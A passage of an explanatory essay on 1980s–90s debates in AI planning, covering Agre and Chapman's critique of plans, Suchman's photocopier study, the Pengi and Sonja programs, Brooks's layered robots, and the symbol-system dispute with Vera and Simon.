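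The most promising reply at Santa Cruz came from Theodore Linden, who chaired the session on how to represent plans. He proposed that planning and execution are relative to a level of detail. The part of a system that plans an errand treats "go to the store" as a step to execute, while the part that chooses the route treats it as a problem to plan. Each level could then have some intelligence. Linden reported that Agre argued against building smart plan users this way because it is difficult, and remarked that the alternatives were not yet clear. Linden's proposal answers the complaint that the executive has no discretion. It does not deal with the breakfast problem, where a low-level fact ought to change a high-level decision, unless the lower levels can send such facts upwards.

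### Which block is A?

Their remaining objection is about reference, the link between the symbols in a plan and the things they stand for. A planner might have the goal ON(A,B), meaning that block A is on block B, and include the action PUT-ON(A,B). To carry it out, the executive has to find out which of the objects in front of it is A. That would be easy if every object had a bar code, but it often takes work to tell apart blocks on a table, cars in a car park, turns on a highway or luggage in an airport, and any sort of knowledge may help. To find your own black suitcase among thirty others, you might look for a scuff, read a label, or remember that a friend has already taken it off the belt.

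Agre and Chapman thought this pointed to a deeper problem. Much of what people do when they follow a plan is working out how it applies to each new situation, and a demonstration leaves this out if its executive automatically knows which block is A.

McDermott conceded most of this. In the workshop report he wrote that issuing a command like PUTON A B does not help control a real robot. Finding the two blocks, gripping one properly, avoiding collisions and verifying the result all have to be part of the behaviour from the start. He also asked whether the robot needs to know which block is A. If people want shiny metal objects on tables, a machine that homes in on shiny things and then on table-like things will do. In the same panel as Agre, Reid Simmons described a robot that collected cups from his laboratory floor in a similar way. Its camera picked out roughly cup-shaped regions, and the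 robot approached each one and mapped it with a sonar on its wrist to check whether it was a cup.

McDermott's 1991 paper defends giving robots names for places and objects. If you want a robot to fetch something from a particular place, you and the robot need a common name for that place. A robot that knows its trips only as something like "move until the light is bright" also can't notice that two of them pass close to each other and could be combined. Some other part of the system must still connect the names to the world, and in Shakey's rooms the SRI group had done much of that work with paint and careful lighting.

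### What the objections support

Agre and Chapman's four objections support two claims. The weaker one is that an agent must check its plan as it carries it out. The example of the closed door is enough to establish this, and few people disputed it. Agre and Chapman noted that researchers had widely recognised the dangers of blind execution by 1988.

The strong claim is that a plan does not determine what an agent does. Instead, it is one resource the agent consults in deciding what to do, much as a walker consults directions. The arguments from detail and reference support this claim best. Two robots could follow the same four-step plan for the red box and take different paths, push from different sides, or even fetch different red boxes, so something besides the plan must determine these differences. The example of the pen on the desk also supports the strong claim, because no list of checks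 in the plan is likely to cover every good reason for abandoning the plan. Intractability supports neither claim, because it concerns how much computation it takes to make a plan, and a plan that took a year to compute could still determine every movement of the robot that received it.

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, draws a related distinction between two senses in which a plan might model action. In the loose sense, a plan merely stands for the action so that people can think about it in advance. In the strict sense, the plan has the same structure as the action, as a model of DNA has the same parts in the same arrangement as the molecule. The objections about detail and reference apply only to the strict sense.

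Agre and Chapman went further. They denied that an agent acts as it does because it has a certain plan, and they held that everyday routines have an order that does not depend on any representation of them. Their four objections do not establish these claims. Each identifies something that a plan cannot supply, but the plan may still supply something else. A plan can leave a great deal open and still be the reason why the robot goes to the store before it pushes anything. Chapman went further still in a 1989 reply to a critic, Matthew Ginsberg, where he wrote that plans and planning are not necessary, "or necessarily useful", in activity. That is hard to reconcile with the memo, which accepts that many activities require plans.

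Part of the dispute is about what "plan" means. McDermott defined a robot's plan as the part of its program whose future execution it reasons about explicitly. On that definition, a plan controls some of the robot's behaviour, and the rest of the program can provide the common sense that Agre and Chapman found missing. The researchers also disagreed about how large a role planning plays. Agre considered the use of plans fairly peripheral, and Linden thought it reasonable to expect at least ten times as much acting as thinking about acting. McDermott accepted that a robot could get by without planning in an environment of its own, but he did not think it could fit into ours.

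## What is a plan for, if it does not dictate each action?

In a study that became her 1985 thesis and 1987 book, Lucy Suchman observed people using plans as one resource among several. She also introduced Agre and Chapman to ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make sense of one another's everyday actions. Ethnomethodology considerably influenced their account of what plans are for.

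### Two ways to cross the sea

Suchman began with a contrast that the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin drew in 1964. A European navigator charts a course before leaving and then relates every move to it, carrying out the steps "almost mechanically". A navigator from the Trukese, islanders of the western Pacific, crosses the open sea without charting a course. He sets off for a particular island and steers by the wind, waves and stars as he finds them. Gladwin thought the only thing here that might count as a plan was the intention to reach that island.

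Suchman concluded that all action, by European and Trukese navigators alike, is situated, meaning that it depends on the particular circumstances. Plans are secondary to it. The European navigator has a chart that describes the voyage, but no chart contains the small corrections that keep a ship on course. Suchman compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, but the traveller has to work out which hill is the one on the map.

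The navigator example illustrates this idea better than it supports it. The European's chart determines where the ship goes, and Suchman had not sailed with either navigator, as her own evidence came from people trying to make photocopies.

### What the photocopier could detect

Users had complained that a large copier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about twenty hours in offices watching new users, and both she and they were confused by the machine. She then videotaped people using a version with an "expert help system", a computer display that gave instructions one step at a time. They were using it for the first time, on jobs she knew to cause trouble. Some worked in pairs, so that they explained to each other, and to the camera, what they thought was going on.

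The user began by answering questions about the originals and the copies wanted, and the program chose a plan to match. To make two-sided copies of a book, for example, the user first had to make a loose copy of its pages. The plan for that stage went roughly like this:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Show the user how to raise the copier's large hinged lid.
3. Show the user how to lay the book on the glass and slide a small cover over it.
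4. Get ready to print.
5. Show the Start button.
6. Print.

The program could detect whether the lid was up, the small cover was closed, or there was paper in the automatic feeder, and what the user selected on the screen. It could not detect what users said, what was printed on a page, or even whether there was a book on the glass. To decide what to display, it started from the last step and worked back to the earliest one whose requirements did not hold, much as PLANEX searched its kernels from the goal backwards. This often worked well. When one pair decided to redo a job at a smaller size, the book was still in place and the cover was closed, so the program skipped steps 2 and 3 and displayed the Start button.

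The same search also misled people. In step 3, the display told users to slide the document cover to the left until it latched. The cover was under the lid, and at least three pairs mistook the whole lid for it. In one pair, a user hesitated because the instruction mentioned sliding left, then shut the lid anyway. The program detected that the lid was down, which meant the requirement for step 2 was no longer met, so it displayed the instructions for raising the lid.

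The users took this as progress, because between people a new instruction normally means that the last one went well. One of them said, "You must have done that." Her partner objected that she hadn't slid anything to the left ("I just banged it down"), but they carried on, raised the lid and arrived back at step 3.

Users who noticed the repetition tried to make sense of it. A person who repeats an instruction may want the action done again, or done properly. It would be very odd for them to repeat it because the listener had just undone an earlier step. One pair decided that the machine would now copy the book by itself, and waited. When nothing happened, they decided that the book must be badly placed, but the copier had no sensor to detect that. Pairs got past the repeated instruction by rereading step 3 and checking it against the parts in front of them until someone spotted the small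 cover.

In another case, the users saw no sign that anything was wrong. They wanted four copies of a multi-page document, and the instructions were to put all the pages in the feeder at once. One of them put in only the first page. The program detected paper in the feeder, and the copier printed four copies of that page. She then replaced it with the second page. The program still detected paper, and displayed the instruction to remove the original. She took this to mean the first page, which she had already removed, so she waited for the copier to copy the second page. The program would not continue until the feeder was empty.

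Suchman admitted that a designer could add a test for a single page. But such a test only substitutes for what a bystander would learn by listening to the users, and she expected some versions of the problem to be harder to test for. Her explanation was that the plan directly determined what the program did, while the users had to work out what the plan meant for the machine in front of them. The study supports this explanation well, but it is weaker as an argument against plans, because a colleague standing beside the copier could have solved both problems with the same list of steps.

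### Three blocks to the subway

Agre and Chapman generalized this observation into a view they called plan-as-communication. On this view, using a plan is like following someone's instructions in ordinary language. A plan is good enough if a sensible person can use it, together with everything else available, to do what it describes.

Their main example is a walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station. They gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions: go left out of the door and down to the end of the street, cross Essex, go left up the hill, take the first right, and the station will be on the left. All three got there without difficulty.

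The directions left out a great deal. Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, which bothered the walkers, but they still went the right way. "The hill" was enough to identify the Avenue de Lafayette, because it was the only hill in sight from that corner. To get to it, the walkers had to make a short detour to the right around a fence and then cross the avenue. There was a parking lot before the first right, which a walker might cut across but had to avoid mistaking for the turn. The directions also relied on a walker knowing how to cross a road and leaving the route if the street was full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

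Agre and Chapman argued that nobody could complete such a list, and that all plans depend on shared understanding in this way. They considered a direction clear enough if a given person will be able to figure it out on the spot, a definition they called almost circular. In practice, the way to find out whether directions are good enough is to have someone try them.

Suchman discusses a study by Julie Burke (1982) that compared ways of teaching someone to assemble a toy water pump. Instructors who were present gave brief descriptions and watched to see whether more was needed. Instructors who had to write or record their instructions in advance tended to explain too much, apparently to prevent problems they would not be there to fix. So how much detail a plan needs depends partly on whether its maker can watch someone carry it out.

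People can also interpret directions wrongly. In *Writing and Representation*, Agre (1988) describes getting lost on the way to a friend's house. The directions included a three-way fork on the right, but he could see only two roads, so he decided a large driveway was the third. He then took the wrong branch at the next split, despite a large hand-painted sign, because he was already looking for a house on the left. A white Honda parked outside one house seemed to match the directions, which made him reluctant to question his earlier decisions. He thought that he "saw what the instructions told me to see". An executive that tested for a three-way fork would have stopped when it didn't find one, whereas Agre's common sense let him continue but made the mistake harder to find.

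Agre and Chapman also claimed that using your own plan is much like using someone else's. Their evidence is thin. Agre mentions that when he counted laps in his head while running, he sometimes forgot whether the number was for the lap he had finished or the one he was starting. This shows that a note to oneself can need interpreting, but a person who makes a plan usually remembers the reasons for it too, while a stranger with a sheet of directions does not know them.

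### When "turn left" does not mean turn left now

To study plan use in a simpler form, Agre and Chapman videotaped people playing arcade games in which two players move through a maze together and fight off monsters. One player often shouted "Turn left!", but the other usually did not turn left at once, and neither thought anything had gone wrong.

Sometimes there was no doorway yet, and turning would have meant running into a wall. Sometimes a monster was waiting behind a door on the right, so the player turned right, killed it and then went left. One player went past the turning to collect a valuable energy pod and came back. If the only possible turning was to the right, a player might assume that her partner had said the wrong word, and turn right without comment. In another game, one player pointed at an imaginary line on the screen and said not to go below it, because monsters would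 come round the corner of a wall. Later everyone went below it. Nobody had withdrawn the instruction, but they all understood it was time to attack those monsters.

Agre and Chapman explained how such short remarks can work using three ideas.

*Indexicality* means that what a remark refers to depends on the circumstances. For example, which corridor "turn left" refers to depends on where the listener is and which way she is heading.

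*Projection* is foreseeing what will probably happen next. A skilled player who hears "No!" can picture what will happen if she ignores the warning.

*Reflexivity* means that the players share an understanding of the game and rely on each other to know that they share it. A listener can't understand "No!" unless she can work out which of her actions the speaker objects to. The speaker therefore has to trust that they both see the listener's actions in the same way, and the listener has to trust that the speaker is relying on this.

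The planners described in earlier sections do project, since they work out the state after each step. They do not need the other two, because their symbols are supposed to refer to the same things regardless of who uses them or where.

### Sonja, a program that takes advice

Chapman (1990), in *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, built a program called Sonja to show that a machine could use instructions in this way. Sonja plays Amazon, a game Chapman wrote, based on the arcade game Gauntlet. The player moves a warrior around a dungeon, shoots ghosts and demons, and collects amulets, keys and knives. Sonja can play by itself at the level of a competent beginner, without making plans. A human adviser can pause the game and type a short instruction like those arcade players shout.

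Sonja chooses its actions using 138 small circuits called proposers. Each one suggests an action, such as heading for a monster, and has a condition for when that action could make sense. Several proposals may compete at any moment. Built-in rules settle some conflicts, for example by ranking one proposal above another. In other cases, Sonja has no good reason to prefer one, such as when it is equally sensible to head for the monster, a pile of bones, something worth picking up, or the stairs.

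An instruction influences Sonja's choice among actions that already make sense. If the adviser types "Get the monster", Sonja stores it in a small memory that adds support to the proposal to head for the monster, and that proposal wins. "Don't bother with that guy" counts against the same proposal, although Sonja may still go after the monster if nothing else makes sense. If no monster is in view, the proposal's condition fails and the instruction cannot make Sonja adopt it. Sonja also uses its simulated vision to look for whatever the instruction mentions.

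Chapman describes a run that shows these parts working together. The warrior is outside a room, with one amulet beside her and two more inside. The adviser types "Go in and get the amulet". Sonja looks for an amulet inside a room, picks one of the two, and heads for the doorway. A ghost blocks the way, so Sonja shoots it but keeps the instruction in memory during the fight. When a demon also blocks the way, the adviser types "Use a knife". Knives can open locked doors or kill monsters, and since there is no door to open, Sonja throws the knife at the demon. Once inside, Sonja turns towards the wrong amulet. The adviser types "No, the other one!", and Sonja goes to the other.

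When an instruction makes no sense, Sonja drops it and prints a complaint such as "What demon?" If an instruction is ambiguous, Sonja chooses arbitrarily without asking. Chapman relied on Sonja and its adviser seeing the game in much the same way, rather than giving the program explicit beliefs about what the adviser believed, as many earlier researchers had done. Sonja usually picks the right amulet because the nearest suitable one is usually the one the adviser means.

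Sonja's abilities are narrow. It recognises a few dozen fixed instructions, and Chapman admitted that a menu would have worked as well as typing. It does not learn from advice, so an adviser has to repeat tips. It gets the positions and types of objects directly from the game's data, so it avoids the hardest problems of vision. When Chapman wrote up the work, he was the only person who had advised Sonja, and he thought he understood the program too well to judge how easy it was to instruct.

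Two other limits of Sonja matter for plans. Sonja can only use an instruction to choose among skills it already has, whereas people often want a plan because they don't yet know how to do something, as with a recipe for an unfamiliar dish. Instructions also reach Sonja at about the moment it needs them, whereas Chapman acknowledged that someone using a plan must also work out which part of it applies now. Sonja does this only in very simple cases, such as "Get the potion and set it off", where it stores two actions in order.

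### How far the evidence goes

This view rests on small sets of observations. The subway example involves three walkers and one short route, and Agre and Chapman did not compare its directions with more detailed ones. The arcade transcripts that Chapman used in designing Sonja cover about an hour of play and some three hundred utterances. Suchman's tapes show in detail how misunderstandings arise, but she did not set out to measure how common they are, and she deliberately chose new users and awkward jobs.

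Agre and Chapman needed only a few clear cases, such as the walk to the subway, to show that people can follow a plan successfully when it leaves most of the action unspecified. Their claim that all plans work this way needs much more evidence. Their best cases involve people who are in the same city or looking at the same screen. Chapman found only three occasions in his transcripts when players had to clear up a misunderstanding, and two of them came while an expert was teaching a complete novice. It is less clear what happens when the planner and the user have little in common, as when an engineer in one country writes a procedure for a technician in another.

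The directions also mattered more than the word "resource" might suggest. The walkers worked out the detours and used common sense, but without the directions they would not have known which way to turn outside the door.

A bigger weakness is that the view does not explain how to make a plan. A classical planner, whatever its faults, has a procedure for finding one. Agre and Chapman thought the endless list of shared understandings cast doubt on any general ability to construct plans, and guessed that people learn to plan by talking while they do things together. They wrote that many of the technical questions were "as yet ill-defined, and certainly unanswered". They did not turn this guess into a method, and in Sonja the adviser does all the planning.

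Suchman accepted that people make plans, though it is easy to read her book as denying it. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes her later explanation: "Definitely people make plans, they refer to them". She added that plans are useful in all sorts of ways, but that a plan doesn't literally get you from one place to another, because you have to apply it to the circumstances you meet. To do that, you must already be able to act sensibly, as Sonja could before anyone typed an instruction.

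## Can an agent act sensibly with no plan at all?

Sonja could play its game even without instructions. Chapman had already tried the same approach with Agre in Pengi, an earlier program that took no instructions. Agre and Chapman (1987) presented Pengi as proof that simple machinery can produce complicated, seemingly planned behaviour without an explicit model of the world. Pengi neither makes nor follows plans. It decides afresh what to do at every tick of a fast clock.

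### The penguin and the bees

Pengi plays Pengo, an arcade game from the early 1980s that Chapman rewrote from memory. The player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes and bees. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, and the penguin can fight back only by kicking ice cubes at the bees. A kicked cube slides in a straight line, kills any creature it hits, and stops when it hits another cube. The bees tend to move towards the penguin but turn at random every few seconds, so the board rarely stays the way a long plan requires.

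Pengi has two parts. One is a simulated visual system that draws on psychologists' findings about attention. It has six markers, like fingers resting on the screen, and a marker on a moving object moves with it. The visual system provides about twenty operations on markers, such as putting one on a bee, checking for empty space between two markers, or comparing distances. Much of the visual processing is faked, as it was in Sonja.

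The other part, a circuit of several hundred logic gates with no memory, picks the actions. At each tick, it takes in the visual system's answers and sends commands to the joystick, the kick button and the visual system. Pengi's only memory is outside the circuit, in the positions of the markers and in delay lines that hold each answer for one extra tick.

Agre explains in his thesis how the two parts produce a simple attack. One marker stays on the penguin and a second on the bee that matters most. A third keeps jumping between moving objects, and when it lands on a bee closer to the penguin, the second marker moves to that bee. A fourth moves through the nearby ice cubes to find one to kick. A cube is suitable if nothing stands between it and the bee, it is not already sliding, and the bee is not about to reach it first. The circuit then proposes lining the penguin up with the cube, running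 to it once they are in line, and kicking it once they are side by side. The circuit checks these conditions continually, so the penguin can abandon the attack halfway if another bee comes too close.

### The-bee-I-am-attacking

A classical planner would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and keep a record of where it is. Pengi's circuit instead represents things like the-bee-I-am-attacking, which may be one bee now and a different one ten seconds later. Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words such as "this" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. A deictic representation identifies a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing.

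Pengi saves a lot of work because it represents objects by their role in what it is doing. A fact about BEE-34 does not carry over to BEE-35, so a planner that names each bee separately needs general rules with variables and a way to work out which object fits each variable. Pengi's rule about the-bee-I-am-attacking applies to whichever bee it is attacking. Pengi can also ignore a bee at the far end of the board until it becomes relevant.

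One disadvantage is that the same object can play two roles without the agent noticing. Agre once used his coffee mug to hold down a newspaper at an outdoor café. When he picked up the mug for a sip, the newspaper started to blow away. He had treated the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the thing holding down his paper as unrelated.

An agent with only deictic representations also cannot keep track of particular individuals. Agre and Chapman explained in a 1986 paper, later reprinted on Chapman's website, Meaningness, that such an agent can detect whether a bowl is present, but not whether it is the same bowl it saw earlier. Agre's thesis considers the problem of tracking one especially dangerous bee. He suggested trying to follow a single monster in a video game, which is next to impossible. People who need to keep track of one thing among many that look alike usually mark it or put it in a special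 place. That is a fair answer for bees, but a weaker one for a robot that has to return a borrowed bowl to the right neighbour. Agre accepted that names are sometimes useful. He thought of them as part of language, which an agent could use in addition to deictic representation.

### One trap, two explanations

Pengi's best trick is trapping a bee that is not in line with any ice cube. Suppose two cubes are in the same row with a gap between them, and the bee is below the space just left of the right-hand cube. If the penguin kicks the left-hand cube to the right, it slides until it hits the other cube and stops directly above the bee. The penguin can then move above that cube and kick it down at the bee.

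A planner would find this sequence by simulating the moves and give the executive a four-step plan. Pengi makes the same four moves, but each has its own trigger.

| Move | Why a simple executive makes it | What Pengi detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the left side of the cube | It is step 1 | No cube is in line with the bee, but this one would stop in line with it if kicked |
| 2. Kick the cube right | It is step 2 | The same layout, with the penguin now beside the cube |
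| 3. Go to the top of the cube | It is step 3 | A nearby cube is in line with the bee |
| 4. Kick the cube down | It is step 4 | The penguin is beside a cube that is in line with the bee, with nothing in between |

Agre and Chapman emphasize the fourth move. The executive kicks because its program counter, the number that records how far it has got, stands at four. Pengi kicks because its visual system detects a cube beside the penguin with a clear path to a bee. Pengi would do the same if the cube had been there since the start of the game or another bee had kicked it there, so it doesn't need a record of the first three moves. If the bee moves away after move 2, Pengi doesn't have to detect that a plan has failed, because the condition for the next move never becomes true and another part of the circuit takes over.

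The comparison is a little unfair to executives, because Shakey's executive, PLANEX, did not count steps. Given the same trap, it would check whether the conditions for the last kick held and kick if they did, whatever had happened before. Pengi still differs in two ways. It checks the current screen instead of a stored model, and it considers every tactic its designers built in, so it can abandon the trap for a better target.

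The first kick is harder to explain than the last. It sends a cube sideways, away from the bee, which makes sense only because of what the penguin can do next. Agre and Chapman worked out this sequence when they designed the circuit, and gave Pengi a way to recognise the layout in which it works, so Pengi does not simulate the moves. Its visual system scans along the row to check that the path is clear and that the second cube is in place to stop the first.

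So Pengi takes the future into account, partly through these visual checks and partly through its designers' knowledge of the game. For this reason Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected when people called Pengi "reactive". When people asked Agre whether the circuit was itself a plan, he replied that it was, if one used the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness". He was right if a plan is a representation of a course of action, since no part of the circuit represents the four moves in order, though someone had to think those moves through before Pengi could make them.

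Agre and Chapman, who built Pengi, gave different accounts of how well it played. Agre thought it played a little better than he did, and said it won from time to time. Chapman, an expert at the game, later told the podcaster Brian Marick in *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain* that it was much worse than a reasonably competent player, although it could track more moving objects than a person can. The two had built in only some of the tactics they had in mind, and they dropped the program soon after publishing it.

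### Order that nobody represents

Agre and Chapman called the trap a routine, meaning a regular pattern of interaction between an agent and its surroundings. Nobody needs to have a description of the routine in their head. In *Situated Activity*, Spector's course notes on Pengi, a penguin follows two rules. It runs away when a bee is chasing it, and it kicks through a wall of ice if it runs into one. The penguin will run, kick, run and kick again for as long as the chase lasts, though neither rule mentions repetition, which comes from the bee and the walls.

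Chapman's example is a stack of unmatched bowls in a graduate student household. You take the first acceptable bowl from the top, eat your cereal, wash the bowl and put it back on top. If the stack runs chipped, good, cracked, good from the top, you skip the chipped bowl and use the one below it, and the order becomes good, chipped, cracked, good. After a few weeks the good bowls are near the top, where they are easiest to reach. If a party scrambles the stack, the same routine sorts it again. All of this happens without anyone deciding to sort the bowls or needing to know that they are being sorted.

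The example shows that orderly results do not prove that anyone had a plan, but it does not show how much of everyday life works this way. Agre and Chapman also described what happens when a routine stops being good enough. Someone vacuuming a dining room may move a chair, vacuum, move another chair and vacuum again, without thinking of this as alternating between two jobs. Once they notice the pattern, they can decide to move all the furniture first. That improvement depends on representing the activity, and it looks a lot like planning. Agre and Chapman suspected that this kind of abstract reasoning grows out of concrete activity, but they did not know how people come to notice such patterns.

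### Who keeps the kitchen tidy

The bowls are convenient because of how people have treated them before. Agre and Horswill made this idea central to *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), published ten years after Pengi. They took the term "lifeworld" from sociology and used it to mean an environment described in terms of what people customarily do in it. A chef and a mechanic who walk into the same kitchen are in different lifeworlds, and so are a person and a cat.

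Their most detailed example is a hospital, where staff control infection through habits. They wash their hands, sterilise instruments after use and disinfect surfaces on a schedule, whether or not anyone thinks they are dirty, and they would keep cleaning even on a day with no patients. Patients always carry germs, and in principle staff could instead monitor every patient constantly and treat any infection that became severe. They could also look for contaminated objects and clean only those, but nobody can see whether an object is sterile. Under the hospital's habits, a tongue depressor in its wrapper counts as clean and one in the bin counts as dirty, so a nurse can use a wrapped one without investigating its history.

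Agre and Horswill list many habits and arrangements that keep decisions from interfering with each other:

- People do different jobs in different places, and store the tools for each job there.
- They put things back and restock the cupboard without any particular meal in mind.
- Most tools are free again as soon as someone has used them. Those that are not, such as bowls and clamps, cause problems mainly when there are too few of them.
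- Kettles whistle, and gas companies add a smell to gas.
- Objects record how far a job has got. A cook does not need to remember breaking the eggs if the broken eggs are in the bowl.

Classical planners search extensively for an order of steps in which no step spoils another, as in the Sussman anomaly. Agre and Horswill argue that people arrange kitchens and workshops so that most orders will work, and they illustrate this with their program Toast. They compared versions of Toast that seemed to make decisions in very different ways and found that all of them chose actions in the same underlying way. The versions differed in how they used the positions and states of objects to record the task's progress.

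The SRI group did something similar for Shakey when they painted its boxes and arranged its lights, and that seemed to count against the robot. By Agre and Horswill's standard, everyone relies on such arrangements. But their examples also suggest that someone else has often done the planning. A nurse can act without a plan partly because other people worked out which instruments to sterilise and when, and a hospital that left this to habit alone would be dangerous.

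### A robot without a map

Pengi operated on a screen, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the same MIT laboratory, built machines that moved around real offices and came to a similar view. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot's internal map is wrong as soon as someone moves a chair, so Brooks thought a robot should look at its surroundings often and store little information about them.

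Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture builds a robot in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors by itself, and the robot works with just the bottom layer before anyone adds the next. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, describe one of his robots in some detail but disagree with his account of it.

The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things. Once a second, its ring of sonars measures the distance and direction of nearby objects. One module checks only for objects directly ahead, and if it detects one, it sends a halt signal to the module that drives the robot forward. Another treats each object as a force pushing the robot away and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, a third module passes it on, and the robot turns to face away from the objects. A person can herd the robot down a corridor by walking towards it, though it has no representation of a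 person or a corridor.

The second layer makes the robot wander, and the third makes it explore by heading for distant places. The upper layers can replace or block messages in the lower ones, which otherwise keep running. Suppose the robot is heading for the far end of a room when somebody steps in front of it. The bottom layer stops it and turns it away. When the person has gone, the exploring layer steers it towards the far end again. The robot has no plan for getting round a person, and the detour happens only because both layers are active at once.

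It is less clear how far this approach can go. Vera and Simon point out that Brooks had aimed for insect-level intelligence by 1990, and say they had seen no report that he succeeded. They also recall that Chuck Thorpe's group at Carnegie Mellon had built robots that found their way around buildings much as Brooks's did. The robots failed badly outdoors, and the group had to rethink almost everything about them. This suggests that the robots owed much of their success to flat floors and plain walls, though it does not prove that layers cannot work outdoors.

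### Things that are not in view

Chapman thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it could do only one thing, did not improve with practice, and could not recognize some kinds of new situations. He saw these as faults of the program, not the approach, and hoped that a way of learning new skills, which Pengi never got, would fix all three.

In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, a 1991 reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised a more general difficulty. He accepted that an agent can manage without internal models when its surroundings contain enough cues to determine what it should do. But for many human activities, the surroundings do not provide enough cues. People take precautions against things that have not happened yet, predict what other people will do, follow a recipe for a dish they have never made, and work out how much paper they need to wrap a parcel. The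 cues they need may be in another room, may not appear until next week, or may not exist at all.

Pengo avoids this problem because the whole board is always on the screen, as Agre acknowledged when he wrote that nothing is ever behind Pengi. The errand with the red box is different, since a robot in the office cannot detect a box in the store next door. It could wander from room to room until it found one, as Brooks's robot might, and in a small building that would be good enough. It could also have a rule that sends it to the store whenever it needs a box. But then the designer has told it about a place it cannot see, and the rule becomes useless if someone moves the boxes. To do better, the robot has to remember where it last saw a box, which is a small model of the world.

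Vera and Simon make the same point with animals. An ant can find its way home by going around each grain of sand as it meets it. A chimpanzee that has seen someone hide food in a familiar area goes straight to the food, even if the person first led the chimpanzee there by a roundabout route. The chimpanzee must know more about the area than it can see at the moment.

Agre and Chapman did not really deny this. They wrote that if Pengo got harder, Pengi might sometimes have to consult a plan to handle a tricky situation or to decide which bees to attack when, and that other activities would need an agent to remember more. Agre worried about building a model when looking would do. In Kirsh's cases there is nothing to look at, so the two positions are compatible. They differ over how much of ordinary life can be handled by looking and how much needs a model.

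### Is Pengi an ordinary symbol system?

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Allen Newell had long argued that intelligence consists of processing symbols. Simon and the psychologist Alonso Vera thought that Pengi and Brooks's robots fitted this theory. They defined a symbol as a pattern inside a system that the system can compare with other patterns and that stands for something, whether an object, a sensation or a movement. They counted the-bee-that-is-chasing-me as a symbol because it stands for whichever bee is doing the chasing. They added that if it were not a symbol, "this" and "she" would not be symbols either.

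They backed this up with a program of the standard kind that behaves as Agre and Chapman recommended. It solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes. The player must move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. With three disks on the left-hand peg and the right-hand peg as the goal, the program goes through these steps:

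1. It looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the goal peg, and finds the large one. The others are on top of it, so it cannot move.
2. It looks for the largest disk in the way, which is the medium one, and decides to move that to the middle peg. The small one is on top of it.
3. It decides to move the small disk to the right-hand peg. Nothing prevents this, so it makes the move.
4. It forgets all of this and looks at the puzzle again.

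The rules solve the three-disk puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible. The program stores no plan or list of goals. If someone moves a disk while the program is running, it continues from the new position, as Pengi would. The program is still an ordinary set of symbolic rules, so using symbols does not require planning.

Suchman had suggested that a canoeist may plan a route through rapids but in effect abandons the plan when handling the boat. Vera and Simon replied that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. In their view, a good plan includes ways of recovering from mistakes, and most plans are strategies for choosing each action based on current information. But such strategies are policies, and if policies count as plans, then Pengi has a plan after all. Agre had already rejected that broad use of the word "plan".

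In his 1988 thesis, he had also answered the suggestion that markers are just variables. A variable links a name to a value inside a machine, whereas a marker links the machine to something outside it, and that link depends on the machine continuing to track the thing. Vera and Simon could accept this and still call a marker a symbol, because they required only that a symbol stand for something.

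William Clancey, who had built expert systems before he turned to situated cognition, argued instead that Vera and Simon had confused two kinds of representation (Clancey 1993, *Situated Action*, a reply to their article of the same main title). A written plan is a representation for the person who reads it, but a pattern in a nerve cell or a strand of DNA represents something only for a scientist who studies it, since the creature that has it never reads it. A definition of "symbol system" that covers vending machines, cats and people also does not help anyone design a better robot.

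### What the dispute was about

Much of this disagreement was about words. Both sides could agree that Pengi has internal signals that correspond to things on the screen and change what it does, and that it has no stored sequence of moves and no simulation of the game. Whether those signals are symbols depends on the definition. Both sides also accepted some form of representation, since Agre and Chapman rejected detailed internal models but presented deictic representation as a new theory of representation. Vera and Simon accepted that people often act without planning.

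Even when the terms are settled, the question of what people actually do remains. Vera and Simon report that beginners at the Tower of Hanoi often use something like the look-again strategy, but that with practice they tend to plan moves for whole piles of disks and remember them. Many also learn a rhythm for which disk to move next, which works well unless they are interrupted. So practice can make people more dependent on plans. Agre and Chapman's account suggests the opposite, since they thought that people plan mainly when their routines break down. But the Tower of Hanoi, which doesn't change while the player thinks, is not much like making breakfast, and neither side compared the two directly.

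Clancey, drawing on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, claimed that the brain forms the structures that coordinate seeing and moving during the activity itself, rather than retrieving stored descriptions and applying them. If so, a symbolic program could describe a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what produces it. Vera and Simon admitted that nobody knew how the brain represents symbols, so the evidence they had in 1993 could not settle whether Clancey was right.

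The most important question for building robots is how an agent gets the right responses. Vera and a group including Newell had written a symbolic program to play *Super Mario Bros. 3*, with deictic categories such as "closest-enemy". Vera and Simon reported that the hard part was learning, and they thought the same had been true of Pengi. Agre and Chapman worked out all of Pengi's responses by hand, and it regularly did silly things in situations they had not covered. Agre thought it very unlikely that any conventional planner could understand a game well enough to produce a circuit like Pengi's by itself.

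## Could the right response to every situation be worked out in advance?

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), the computer scientist Marcel Schoppers described a planner that outputs a set of responses to possible situations instead of a sequence of steps. He called this output a universal plan because it compactly represents every classical plan for reaching the goal. It is a policy, and events around the robot determine which part of it the robot uses. If the plan covers every situation, no surprise can force the robot to plan again.

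### Blocks and a baby

Schoppers tested the idea on a robot arm that stacks blocks on a table while a mischievous baby interferes. The baby flattens towers, snatches blocks out of the robot's hand and throws them. In a later patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, Schoppers adds that the robot may not touch the baby or keep anything out of the baby's reach, but it can have any sensors.

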